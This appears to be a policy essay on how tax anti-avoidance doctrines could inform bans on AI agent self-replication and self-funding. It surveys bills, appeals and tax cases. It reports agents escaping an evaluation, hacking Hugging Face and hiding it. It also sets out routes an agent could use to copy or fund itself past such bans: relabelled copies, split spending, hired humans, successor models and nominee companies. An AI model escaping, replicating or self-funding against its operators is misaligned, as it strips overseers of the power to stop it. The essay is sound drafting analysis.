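# Anti-avoidance doctrines in tax, money-laundering and firearms law as models for bans on AI agent replication and self-funding

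## What bans on agent replication and self-funding would forbid, and how they could be sidestepped

Anti-avoidance doctrines are legal rules against following the wording of a prohibition while defeating its purpose. Tax law has the most. Tax courts can treat a transaction according to what it achieved rather than its label, and many countries have added a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR), a statute that cancels the benefit of arrangements that defeat the purpose of other tax rules. US money-laundering law makes it a crime to split up a large cash deposit so that the bank doesn't have to report it. Firearms law punishes the straw purchaser, who buys a gun for someone else and conceals the fact. Company law in many countries requires companies to disclose their beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls them.

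Since 2024, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed limits on what AI agents may do or be able to do. An AI agent is a program, usually a large language model connected to software tools, that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Some proposals concern agents that copy themselves onto other computers, and some concern agents that obtain the money that keeps them running. The worry in both cases is loss of control. An operator can switch off an agent that runs on one machine at the operator's expense, but this is much harder once the agent has copies elsewhere and pays its own bills. Anyone who wants the forbidden result will look for another way to reach it, as taxpayers do, and the number of other ways depends on exactly what the ban forbids.

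### Replication and self-funding

Agent replication means an AI agent causing a working copy of itself to run on other computing resources. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which tests models for dangerous abilities, uses a similar definition. Its paper *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes self-replication as happening when models "autonomously deploy a complete, functional replica onto other machines without human supervision".

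That works well for an experiment, where the researchers decide in advance what counts as a replica and can inspect the target machine afterwards. In a statute, the same wording would cover less than it seems to. An agent has several parts: the model, the program that connects the model to its tools, a stored memory, and the passwords or keys that open its accounts. Many agents have no copy of the model and instead send requests to one that a company hosts, paying by use. If such an agent sets up its program, memory and keys on a second server and keeps calling the same hosted model, there are now two agents, but a defendant could argue that nobody deployed a "complete" replica because the model has not moved.

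Qu, Zhao and colleagues, whose paper *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) discusses agents that could support themselves economically, would probably count this as reproduction. To them, it matters that each new instance runs independently and can earn, adapt and reproduce. They also group copying with migration, where the agent moves to a new host. A move that deletes the original leaves the number of agents unchanged, but it lets the agent escape an operator who was about to switch the original off. The phrase "working copy" follows their approach, so the test is whether another agent is running, wherever the model is.

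Their criterion for when copying makes an agent hard to remove is a comparison of two rates:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts or authorities remove them. If ten copies appear each day and hosts remove eight, the population grows by two a day. To be useful, a ban has to slow copying or speed up removal enough that λ_takedown exceeds λ_spawn, but it doesn't have to stop every copy.

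Self-funding means an AI agent obtaining and spending money that pays for its own continued running. Qu and colleagues give it a break-even condition, which an agent meets when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are inference (running the model), outside tools and services, rented computing and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. In the paper's examples, one agent wrote over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a different system reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations, or $168 for a week of continuous use. An agent with that income and that hourly cost would have about $32 a week left for any expense the hourly figure leaves out. This calculation is hypothetical, because nobody has shown one system with both that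 income and that cost.

Break-even is a sensible economic threshold but would be a poor legal one. It depends on an expectation, which an inspector cannot observe, and on the period chosen. An agent that loses money from Monday to Thursday and recovers it on Friday breaks even when measured weekly but not when measured daily. The definition used here therefore does not require break-even, and an agent that earns half its running costs and gets the rest from a sponsor counts as partly self-funding.

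Qu and colleagues arrange these abilities in four levels. A Level 1 agent can use tools but depends on a human sponsor for accounts and computing. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but still runs on one host, so closing its hosting account stops it however much money it has. A Level 3 agent can set up copies of itself elsewhere, and a Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code when platforms act against it. A ban on self-funding would first apply at Level 2, and a ban on replication at Level 3.

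The evidence that agents can replicate is stronger than the evidence that they can fund themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tasks had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. Rough's *AI safety* (2026), written for the House of Commons Library, recounts that in the summer of 2026 agents running on an OpenAI model escaped an internal evaluation, got online, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. The agents did not replicate, but getting onto other people's machines is one of the skills that unauthorised copying would require. On self-funding, Qu and colleagues found in April 2026 only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. They cite the Remote Labor Index,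 a benchmark built from freelance projects, on which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the work. That figure is best read as a minimum, because models have since been improving faster. The evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

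### Laws, bills and appeals

The only texts in force that bear on agent replication and self-funding are four American state laws on legal personhood, and they forbid neither. The other texts are bills or appeals.

The appeals address replication most directly. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement of red lines for AI, under which no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people signed in September 2025, lists autonomous self-replication among the things governments might prohibit. It urges them to agree on such prohibitions by the end of 2026, now less than four weeks away. The American government is unsympathetic. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar,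 Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026.

The most specific wording on self-funding is British. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as it explains in ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill's main object is to ban superintelligence, but it also restricts "precursors". The May 2026 draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, has a list of four precursor skills:

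- cybersecurity attack
- human manipulation
- financial resource acquisition
- high-risk technology development, such as weapons

Financial resource acquisition means the ability to independently obtain or control money, credit or revenue-generating activity "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources". This is close to self-funding, but it does not require the agent to break even. An agent that can earn enough to rent one server has this ability, even if it runs at a loss.

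Replication is not on the list, although Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be capable of "replicating itself". Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the remark. A minister could add replication later through regulations, which Parliament would have to approve. The current draft deals with copies of a system mainly after a conviction, when the court must order the forfeiture of model weights and any "copy, derivative, or backup".

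The draft makes it an offence to engage in developing superintelligence, or in facilitating its development, either intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Activities designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill count as facilitating, so a company that trains a model to be better at making money on its own risks prosecution. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A person who sets an existing model to work paying its own hosting bills may have improved nothing, and so may fall outside the offence. The agent itself commits no offence by earning money, because only people, companies and other bodies capable of legal liability can commit one.

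The details on precursor skills above come from ControlAI's May draft, and the bill introduced in September may differ. The definition of superintelligence that Out-Law quotes from the introduced bill differs from the draft's by one word ("capability" for "capabilities"), and the bill's stated purpose is the same. The May draft also has drafting errors that the sponsors would need to fix before a case reached court, because defence lawyers look for them. For instance, section 20 sets the penalty for an offence under section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9).

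The bill is unlikely to pass. Parliament set its second reading for 13 November, but *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government opposes it, although more than 70 MPs and peers had written to the prime minister in its support. Private members' bills very rarely become law in any case. The government is exploring narrower measures targeted at national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). As of October, Rough notes, it had introduced no legislation on the most powerful models and had not used the powers to make AI safety regulations that it gained in the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

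In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, three weeks after the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, had announced it as forthcoming. It is now S. 5493 in the Senate. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules. It would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and it lists six. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

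- automating or greatly accelerating AI research
- circumventing restrictions to hack into computers
- uplifting the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

Neither replication nor self-funding is among these five, though a prosecutor could argue that either one "could lead to" superintelligence. People would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill.

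The bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the present term ends in early January 2027. Casar has said he wants a "skinny bill" in the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. On the day of the unveiling, Representative Ro Khanna issued a statement calling for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

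Two other federal bills mention self-replication but would only have the government study it. Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, as posted on congress.wiki, would have the government test advanced systems and report to Congress on abilities that include self-replication. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a National Institute of Standards and Technology research programme on monitoring systems for self-replication and preventing it.

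The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee have enacted laws that exclude artificial intelligence from legal personhood. Bills in Ohio (House Bill 469) and Missouri (the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act) would go further and bar AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts. These provisions determine legal ownership, but an agent can keep running without it. Qu and colleagues point out that whoever holds the cryptographic key to a digital wallet controls the money in it, with no check on legal identity. An agent barred from owning property could therefore still spend from a wallet if it held the key. A property exclusion helps more indirectly, by leaving the agent with no claim in court if someone takes the money away and by pushing the search for a responsible party back towards people.

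| Text | Status in December 2026 | Replication | Self-funding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing statement; Global Call for AI Red Lines | Appeals | Ruled out without human approval | Not named |
| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Bill, opposed by the government | Not a listed skill in the May draft | Listed as a skill in the May draft |
| Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493) | Bill | Not among the five traits in press accounts | Not among the five traits in press accounts |
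| Khanna's statement on China | Appeal | Not named | Not named |
| Hawley (S. 2938) and Sherman bills | Bills | Testing and research only | Not named |
| Ohio and Missouri bills | Bills | Not covered | No property for AI systems |
| Idaho, North Dakota, Utah, Tennessee | Law | Not covered | No legal personhood for AI systems |

The British and the Sanders–Casar bills mainly target what a system can do. This makes them harder to avoid, since a developer cannot escape by having the system achieve the same result another way, but it also makes them broad. Reason objects that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw systems already in use, because its sponsors' press release says that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The objection has merit, because a trait that capable models share is a poor way to separate dangerous systems from ordinary ones. A ban on the act itself would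 leave ordinary use alone, but would be much easier to get round.

### An illustrative ban

The following two-part ban on acts is an invented example and comes from no bill:

- **Rule R:** no agent may start a copy of itself without a person's prior approval.
- **Rule F:** no agent may spend more than $1,000 a day on its own running without such approval.

Rule R has no threshold, so a single unapproved copy breaks it. Rule F sets a threshold on spending, rather than on earning or breaking even, because a payment leaves a record that an inspector can check. The $1,000 figure is arbitrary. At the dollar an hour mentioned earlier, an agent spends $24 a day, so Rule F would let a cheap agent fund itself indefinitely. The rule would cover only an agent that spent far more on itself or paid for about forty others.

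Neither rule specifies what counts as "a copy" when the model is hosted on someone else's server, whether the person who approves a copy must know what it is for, or whether one approval can cover a thousand copies. A real statute would have to settle these questions.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Avoidance means arranging one's affairs to escape a rule's effect without breaking its wording, while evasion means breaking the rule and hiding the breach. An operator who caps an agent's spending at $990 a day because of Rule F is avoiding the rule, and few people would object. If the agent spends $5,000 and the operator alters the logs to show $900, the operator is evading it. Better drafting, or judges who read a rule in light of its purpose, can deal with avoidance. They do little about evasion, because the rule is already clear and the difficulty is finding out what happened.

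Many cases fall in between. An operator might run six agents that each spend $900 a day and share one memory, one set of instructions and one bank balance. These could count as six agents, each within the limit, or as one agent spending $5,400 a day. Until a court or regulator decides what "an agent" is, nobody can say whether the operator has broken Rule F.

The economist Arthur Seldon named this middle ground "avoision" in a debate about British tax in 1979. Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian brought the word into AI policy in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), which studies how firms might reduce their burden under the EU AI Act. The paper sorts the strategies by how exposed a firm is to the Act, which depends on whether its activity falls within the Act's scope, whether an exemption applies, and whether the activity falls into a category with heavier duties. In each case,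 a firm may change how it is organised, for instance which company does what, or how its technology works.

Yew and colleagues' scheme fits a ban on agents' acts fairly well. On scope, ControlAI's draft exempts activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom and covers those where "a substantial part" of the steps takes place there. A firm that keeps a few engineers in London and everything else abroad could plausibly argue that it is not covered. On exemptions, Rule R permits any copy that a person has approved, so an operator could sign a single approval in January for every copy the agent may make that year. The $1,000 line in Rule F is a category boundary, which creates the usual temptation to stay just under it. The scheme fits less well in that it was written with firms in mind, which have lawyers and something to lose, whereas under Rules R and F the software itself might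 pick the strategy.

### Five routes round the ban

The easiest way to sidestep Rule R, which forbids an agent to start a copy of itself, is for the operator to record the second instance as a backup, a migration or an extra worker process. This is hard to police because such descriptions are often true, and operators start backup instances for ordinary reasons every day. A regulator would have to check whether the new instance has the first one's memory and instructions, and whether it keeps running if the first one stops.

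Splitting works wherever a rule sets a numerical limit. An agent that needs $3,000 worth of computing for one job can stay under the limit in Rule F by paying $750 on each of four days. The operator with six agents at $900 each has split by agent instead of by day. A lawmaker can respond by adding the parts together, but must then decide which parts belong together and over how long a period. The same pattern can be innocent, as when someone buys $750 of computing on each of four days because the work takes four days.

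An agent can sidestep Rule R by using another person, because the rule binds only agents. It could hire a freelancer through an online marketplace and send instructions for starting the copy. On a literal reading, the freelancer started the copy and the agent did not. The freelancer may not know what the program is, or may know and do it anyway for the fee. ControlAI's draft tries to close this route for its precursor skills by testing whether human involvement is merely nominal.

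An agent can get around a ban on making "a copy of itself" by starting a new agent on a different model of about the same ability and handing over its memory, instructions and accounts. The successor is not a copy, and might score differently on every benchmark, but anyone trying to shut the operation down faces the same problem as if it were. The Beijing scientists' red line addresses this by also covering the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. Sanders and Casar similarly cover systems that "can easily be modified" to reach superintelligence. Such wording covers more cases but makes the ban's limits less certain, because whenever an agent sets up another to help with a task, someone has to judge whether the two are similar enough for the ban to apply.

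Hiding who controls an asset is mainly a way around Rule F. For example, a small company might rent servers for $4,000 a day. Its sole director would be a nominee, who holds the office on someone else's behalf and signs whatever the agent drafts. The accounts would show a company paying for its own computing, which no rule forbids, and the agent would not appear in them. Ohio's bill has clauses meant to trace such assets back to the people responsible for the system. Tracing could be difficult even when nobody is lying. Qu and colleagues describe three ways an agent's copies and its developer might share money: each copy keeps its own wallet, all copies draw on one wallet that the developer set up, or each copy keeps a private wallet and passes part of any surplus to a second wallet shared with the developer. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. In the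 third, the developer receives a regular income from the agent but does not control the wallet that covers its running costs, and so could truthfully say that the agent's spending was not the developer's.

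## Substance over form in tax law

Relabelling would be the easiest way around Rule R, and tax courts have dealt with that kind of tactic for ninety years. They look past the label to the result, a practice called substance over form. American courts turned the idea into separate doctrines that can defeat a taxpayer who has followed the letter of the code. British courts use it more modestly, as a way of reading statutes.

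### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all of the United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares in another company, Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had simply handed them over, she would have received a dividend and owed tax on their full value. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) describes what she did instead:

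- On 18 September she had a new company, Averill, set up in Delaware.
- On 21 September United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory.
- On 24 September Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to her.

She sold them immediately for $133,333.33. After subtracting a cost of $57,325.45, she reported a capital gain of $76,007.88.

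The Court said only that a dividend would have meant "a much larger tax", but the rates of the time put a rough upper limit on her saving. Long-term gains were taxed at 12.5%, or about $9,500 on the gain she reported. The top rate on dividends was 20%, or about $26,700 on the full sale price. She therefore saved at most about $17,000, and probably less, because the lower parts of a large income were taxed at lower rates.

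The tax code let shareholders receive shares tax-free in a corporate reorganization. It defined a reorganization to include any transfer of a company's assets to a second company that the first company or its shareholders then controlled. Gregory's transfer met the literal wording of this definition. The tax commissioner nevertheless treated all the steps involving Averill as "nullities", according to the appeal court's decision in *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), and taxed her on a dividend. A tax tribunal sided with Gregory, but the appeal court reversed its decision and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal.

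The justices accepted that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less, and set aside Gregory's motive. They asked whether she had done "the thing which the statute intended". They read "reorganization" to mean rearranging a business, and Averill had no business. It was a valid company, but it only held some shares for three days and passed them on.

### The step-transaction doctrine

Averill was an unnecessary stop on a short journey, and American courts have a doctrine for such stops. In a Tax Court passage that The Tax Adviser's *step transaction doctrine* quotes, a taxpayer who wants to get from point A to point D goes by way of B and C purely for the tax result. A court may then ignore or rearrange B and C. It can use one of three tests to decide whether separate steps belong together:

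- **End result:** the taxpayer intended the steps from the outset as parts of one plan to reach a particular outcome.
- **Interdependence:** the steps depend on each other so closely that one would have been pointless without the rest.
- **Binding commitment:** when taking the first step, the taxpayer was already under a legal obligation to take the later ones.

Courts seldom use the binding-commitment test. Most have found it far too rigid, according to California Tax Lawyer (2002). Their objection is understandable, because a taxpayer who controls every company involved does not need a contract.

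In *Associated Wholesale Grocers, Inc. v. United States* (1991), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the doctrine to a company's attempt to deduct a loss of $2,353,258 on a subsidiary. The company owned 99.97% of the subsidiary, Weston, which held several supermarkets. The tax code barred a parent from deducting such a loss if it liquidated a subsidiary after owning at least 80% of it throughout. On 23 December 1980, the company merged Weston into a firm owned by a man who wanted one of the supermarkets, then immediately bought back everything else. On paper, its ownership had briefly lapsed, but the court treated the merger and repurchase as a single liquidation and disallowed the deduction.

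The opinion also discusses an earlier case, Granite Trust (1956), that reached the opposite result. A company facing a similar rule sold twenty shares in its subsidiary and gave two to charity, purely to escape the rule, and the court allowed the loss because the sales were real. If a buyer had gone bankrupt the next day, the shares would have gone to the buyer's creditors. Tax planning does not trigger the doctrine if a step has consequences that the taxpayer cannot undo.

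The end-result test would help in applying Rule R to an agent that saves its memory to a second server on Monday, installs its program there on Tuesday and has a scheduler start it on Wednesday. Together these steps plainly amount to starting a copy, even though no single step does.

### The economic substance doctrine

A different line of cases asks whether a transaction had any point apart from the tax. Congress wrote this doctrine into the tax code in 2010, as 26 U.S.C. 7701(o). Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

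1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

Before 2010, some appeal courts required both conditions, some accepted either, and others weighed a range of factors, as the U.S. Tax Court recounts in *Patel v. Commr* (2025). The statute now requires both and defines "transaction" to include a series of transactions.

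Knetsch v. United States (1960) illustrates the first condition. Karl Knetsch borrowed $4 million at 3.5% interest to buy bonds that grew at 2.5%. Before tax he was losing about $40,000 a year, so the deal made sense only if he could deduct the interest. The Supreme Court refused the deduction.

If a transaction fails the economic substance test, the taxpayer owes the tax and a penalty of 20% of the underpayment, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction adequately. On an underpayment of $1 million, inadequate disclosure adds $200,000 to the penalty. Both penalties are strict, so a reasonable belief that the transaction was lawful is no defence, as Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) explains. The Tax Court held in Patel that taxpayers must disclose the transaction with the tax return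 and cannot wait until an audit.

The lower penalty rate for disclosure would be worth adopting in a replication law. An operator who was unsure whether a new instance counted as a copy would have a reason to report it, and the regulator would learn of the instance while it could still be switched off.

### When the doctrine is "relevant"

Section 7701(o) doesn't define when the economic substance doctrine is "relevant". It requires courts to decide this as if Congress had never passed the section, which is awkward because earlier courts either applied the doctrine or didn't, without using the term.

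The leading case concerns Project Soy, a plan by the telecommunications company Liberty Global to exploit a gap in the 2017 tax reform. An American parent owed a certain tax on a foreign subsidiary's earnings only if it held the subsidiary on the last day of the tax year. Over four days in December 2018, the company took three steps that created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper in its Belgian subsidiary. It then sold the subsidiary to its British parent before the year ended. Because of the paper earnings, the company could treat its $2.4 billion gain as a dividend, and a deduction for foreign dividends cancelled the whole amount. Liberty Global sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

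Liberty Global conceded that the first three steps failed both conditions. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant, because it had complied with the code and some of the steps were ordinary business choices. The Tenth Circuit rejected this argument by two votes to one in April 2026 (*Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States*). The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. It judged Project Soy as a whole, since otherwise advisers could protect any scheme by including an ordinary step. The government won under this general doctrine after losing the specific regulation that the Treasury had issued in 2019 to close the gap. The trial court had struck down that regulation because the public had no chance to comment first.

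Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that the doctrine is relevant only when the tax provision at issue depends on economic reality or motive, as provisions with words like "loss", "owner" and "indebtedness" do. She put Gregory in this group because the dispute was over whether a "reorganization" had really happened. She contrasted it with Cottage Savings (1991), in which the Supreme Court let a taxpayer deduct losses because they were genuine, even though the sale was made to generate them. She wrote that the majority's test gives the government a "blank check" against transactions it dislikes.

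The Tax Court's view is closer to Eid. In Patel, it held that a court must decide relevance separately, before it reaches the two conditions, by looking at how earlier courts treated similar transactions. The Patels still lost. They had used microcaptive insurance, in which a business deducts the premiums it pays to a small insurer under the same control. In August 2026 the full Tenth Circuit declined to rehear Liberty Global's case, with three of its twelve judges voting to rehear it, so the Tenth Circuit and the Tax Court still disagree.

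Jack Townsend argues in Federal Tax Procedure Blog's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026) that the Tenth Circuit majority was right and that the word "relevant" adds no extra requirement. Townsend thinks the penalty would apply even if it did, because the penalty also covers transactions that fail "any similar rule of law". In May, the blog reported that the Tax Court had upheld the 40% penalty in another microcaptive case, Kadau, and called the result unsurprising.

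The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* objects that many innocent decisions have some tax motive. A paper industry group objects to strict penalties without fair notice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global*. Both worries are reasonable, but Liberty Global is a poor example of an innocent taxpayer caught by surprise, because its executives knew before they finalized the plan that the Treasury might close the gap retroactively.

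This dispute is a reason to word a replication ban in terms of the result it forbids. Even a judge who shares Eid's view can look at what is actually running if the statute forbids "a working copy", but such a judge would have little reason to look past the wording of a ban on "transferring model weights to another machine".

### The British approach

Four months after Gregory, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided the Duke of Westminster's case (reported in 1936) in favour of form. The Duke had signed deeds promising his gardener and other staff weekly payments for years to come. They kept working for him on the understanding that they would claim only enough on top of these payments to make up their usual wages. The Duke could deduct payments under a deed from his taxable income, but not wages. The tax authority said the payments were wages in substance. The judges disagreed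 by four to one, because the deeds created genuine legal rights that did not depend on the work.

The position changed with W.T. Ramsay v Inland Revenue Commissioners (1981). Ramsay, a farming company with a taxable gain from selling land, bought a ready-made scheme from a promoter. The scheme produced a supposedly tax-free gain and a nearly equal, supposedly deductible loss, leaving the company no better or worse off apart from fees. The House of Lords considered the steps together rather than in isolation and found no loss of the kind the statute covered.

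Barclays Mercantile Business Finance v Mawson (2004) settled a two-decade argument among lawyers by holding that Ramsay had not created a special rule for tax avoidance. A Barclays company had bought a gas pipeline from the Irish gas board for about £91 million, leased it back, and claimed the tax allowance for spending on equipment. Most of the money ended up back within the Barclays group, on deposit, and the tax authority argued that there had been no real spending. The judges held that the allowance depended only on whether the lessor had spent money on equipment for its leasing trade, which it had, and not on what the seller then did with the money.

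After Mawson, a British court works out the purpose of the provision and then decides whether it covers the facts, "viewed realistically". There is no separate anti-avoidance doctrine, so the parties cannot first dispute when one is relevant. The drawback is that the outcome depends on the provision, and a narrow one, as in Mawson, protects a contrived arrangement.

### What counts as the substance of replication

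Suppose an agent called Clerk answers customers' questions for a shop, and Rule R applies to it. Consider three events, none of which a person has approved:

- Clerk has a program called Porter launched on a rented server. Porter has Clerk's memory and pursues Clerk's goals.
- Clerk's server fails overnight, and Clerk restores itself from the previous evening's backup on a spare machine.
- Customers flood in during a sale, and Clerk goes from 4 running instances to 40.

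Most people would want Rule R to cover Porter but not the restored backup or the 36 extra instances. Read literally, it comes close to doing the opposite, because the backup and the extra instances are copies that an agent started, while Porter's owner could at least argue that a program with a different name is a different program. A court that looked to substance would dismiss the argument about the name, as the Supreme Court dismissed the label "reorganization". It would then face the harder question of what the substance of replication is.

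In a tax case, a judge can subtract the tax saving from a transaction's return and see whether any profit remains. By that baseline, Knetsch lost $40,000 a year. Replication has no common unit like money, and the obvious baselines for it give different answers.

| Event | Are more agents running? | Is the operation harder to stop? | Would it have happened without the ban? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
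| Porter | Yes | Yes, if the operator doesn't know about it | Perhaps, but probably under Clerk's name |
| Restored backup | No, if the original has stopped | No, if the operator controls the spare machine | Yes |
| Scaling for the sale | Yes, 36 more | No | Yes |

The last column adapts the second condition of 7701(o), which requires a purpose apart from the tax. This test works well against disguises, because giving Porter a new name has little point except to get round Rule R. But it would miss Clerk openly copying itself to a hundred rented servers to finish a job faster, because that has a good purpose apart from the ban. Rule R is supposed to put such copying before a person first. In tax, the first condition would act as a second check, but it needs a baseline.

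Only the legislature can supply one, by saying which result it fears. If it fears agents that people cannot switch off, a court could ask whether anything would continue Clerk's work after the operator gave the ordinary order to stop. Porter would, but the restored backup and the extra instances would not, as long as the order reached them too. If the operator had shut Clerk down deliberately and Clerk then restored itself, the backup would count as a forbidden copy under the same test, which seems right.

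This stop test is the most promising of the candidates, but it does not limit the number of instances. Clerk could grow to 40,000 instances and still pass, as long as one command stopped them all. A legislature worried about growth itself, or about the computing power an agent could gather, would also have to cap that number, with an exception for services that routinely scale up. If the statute left these policy choices open, judges would have to guess at them and would in effect be making law.

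### Is purposive reading enough?

Judges could arguably manage without all this detail. They already infer the purpose of statutes, and a sentence at the start of the act, such as "the purpose of this rule is to keep every agent within reach of a person who can stop it", would give them most of what they need. A congressional committee said in 2010 that a tax system based strictly on rules cannot deal efficiently with every conceivable transaction. The same is surely true of rules for software, which people can rearrange more easily than they can rearrange companies. Purposive reading also protects the innocent, because a court that knows what Rule R is for has a reason to exempt the restored backup, which a literal reading does not provide.

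This is convincing for civil remedies. But Gregory and the British cases were about how much tax someone owed, while the current British and American bills on superintelligence include long prison terms, and courts read criminal statutes more narrowly. Under the rule of lenity, American judges resolve serious doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour, and British judges have a similar principle. In McBoyle v. United States (1931), a man had been convicted over a stolen aeroplane under an act against taking stolen motor vehicles across state lines. An aeroplane can carry off stolen value as well as a car can, and the act's definition covered any "self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". The Supreme Court still overturned the conviction, because in everyday speech a vehicle is something that runs on land. Garland v. Cargill (2024), which held that the statutory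 definition of a machine gun does not cover bump stocks, shows that the Court is still willing to read statutes this way. Lenity applies only to doubt that remains after a court has used its other tools, including the statute's purpose, but a defence lawyer for whoever launched Porter would still cite McBoyle.

Purposive reading is also slow. Project Soy took four days, and the Tenth Circuit finished with the case more than seven and a half years later. The delay is tolerable in tax because the government can collect the money afterwards with interest. But an agent that copies itself faster than hosts can remove the copies would keep spreading during an appeal.

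A statute could let a regulator order the immediate shutdown of anything that is a copy in substance, with a court reviewing the order afterwards, and reserve prison for conduct that falls within an exact definition. Porter would go offline the same day, whatever its name, and the person responsible would face a criminal charge only if the definition clearly covered their conduct.

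## General anti-avoidance rules

A legislature can write the anti-avoidance principle into statute so that judges don't have to infer it. In tax law, such a provision is called a general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR). Australia adopted its present rule in 1981, Canada followed in 1988, and the UK in 2013. A 2016 directive requires every EU member state to have one for company tax.

Most GAARs have the same five parts:

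- **An arrangement:** the steps the taxpayer took, whether one transaction or a series.
- **A benefit:** the tax that the taxpayer saved or postponed by taking them.
- **A purpose test:** whether saving tax was a sufficiently important reason for the steps.
- **A test of abuse:** whether the result defeats what the legislature was trying to do.
- **A consequence:** usually a fresh calculation of the tax, sometimes with a penalty.

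The definitions of arrangement and benefit are so wide that they rarely decide a case. Countries differ mainly over purpose and abuse.

### The British, Canadian, Australian and EU rules

The British rule is in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*. Its purpose test is easy to meet, since it must only be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of the arrangements, whatever the taxpayer actually had in mind. Abuse is much harder to prove. Under the "double reasonableness" test, the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), must establish that using the scheme "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". According to HMRC's *General anti-abuse rule (GAAR) guidance* (2020), the court must not only find the scheme unreasonable but also conclude that nobody could reasonably take the opposite view. HMRC therefore loses if informed people disagree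 about a scheme and both sides have sensible arguments.

The guidance says, for example, that a hairdresser may take tax into account when choosing whether to trade alone or through a company. But a loss-making company may not in effect sell its losses to an unrelated profitable company, because Parliament legislated to stop that. The guidance also rejects the approach of older cases such as the Duke of Westminster's, in which judges treated ingenuity in avoiding tax as legitimate. The rule is deliberately limited, however, and does not apply to arrangements that simply benefit from established international tax rules. This excludes many of the multinational cases that caused public anger before 2013.

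Before HMRC makes a final decision to apply the rule, it must ask an independent advisory panel whether the arrangements were a reasonable course of action. A court must take the panel's opinion into account but need not follow it. If HMRC wins, it makes "just and reasonable" adjustments to the tax. Arrangements made since September 2016 also carry a penalty of 60% of the advantage, so a taxpayer who tried to save £100,000 would owe that sum plus £60,000.

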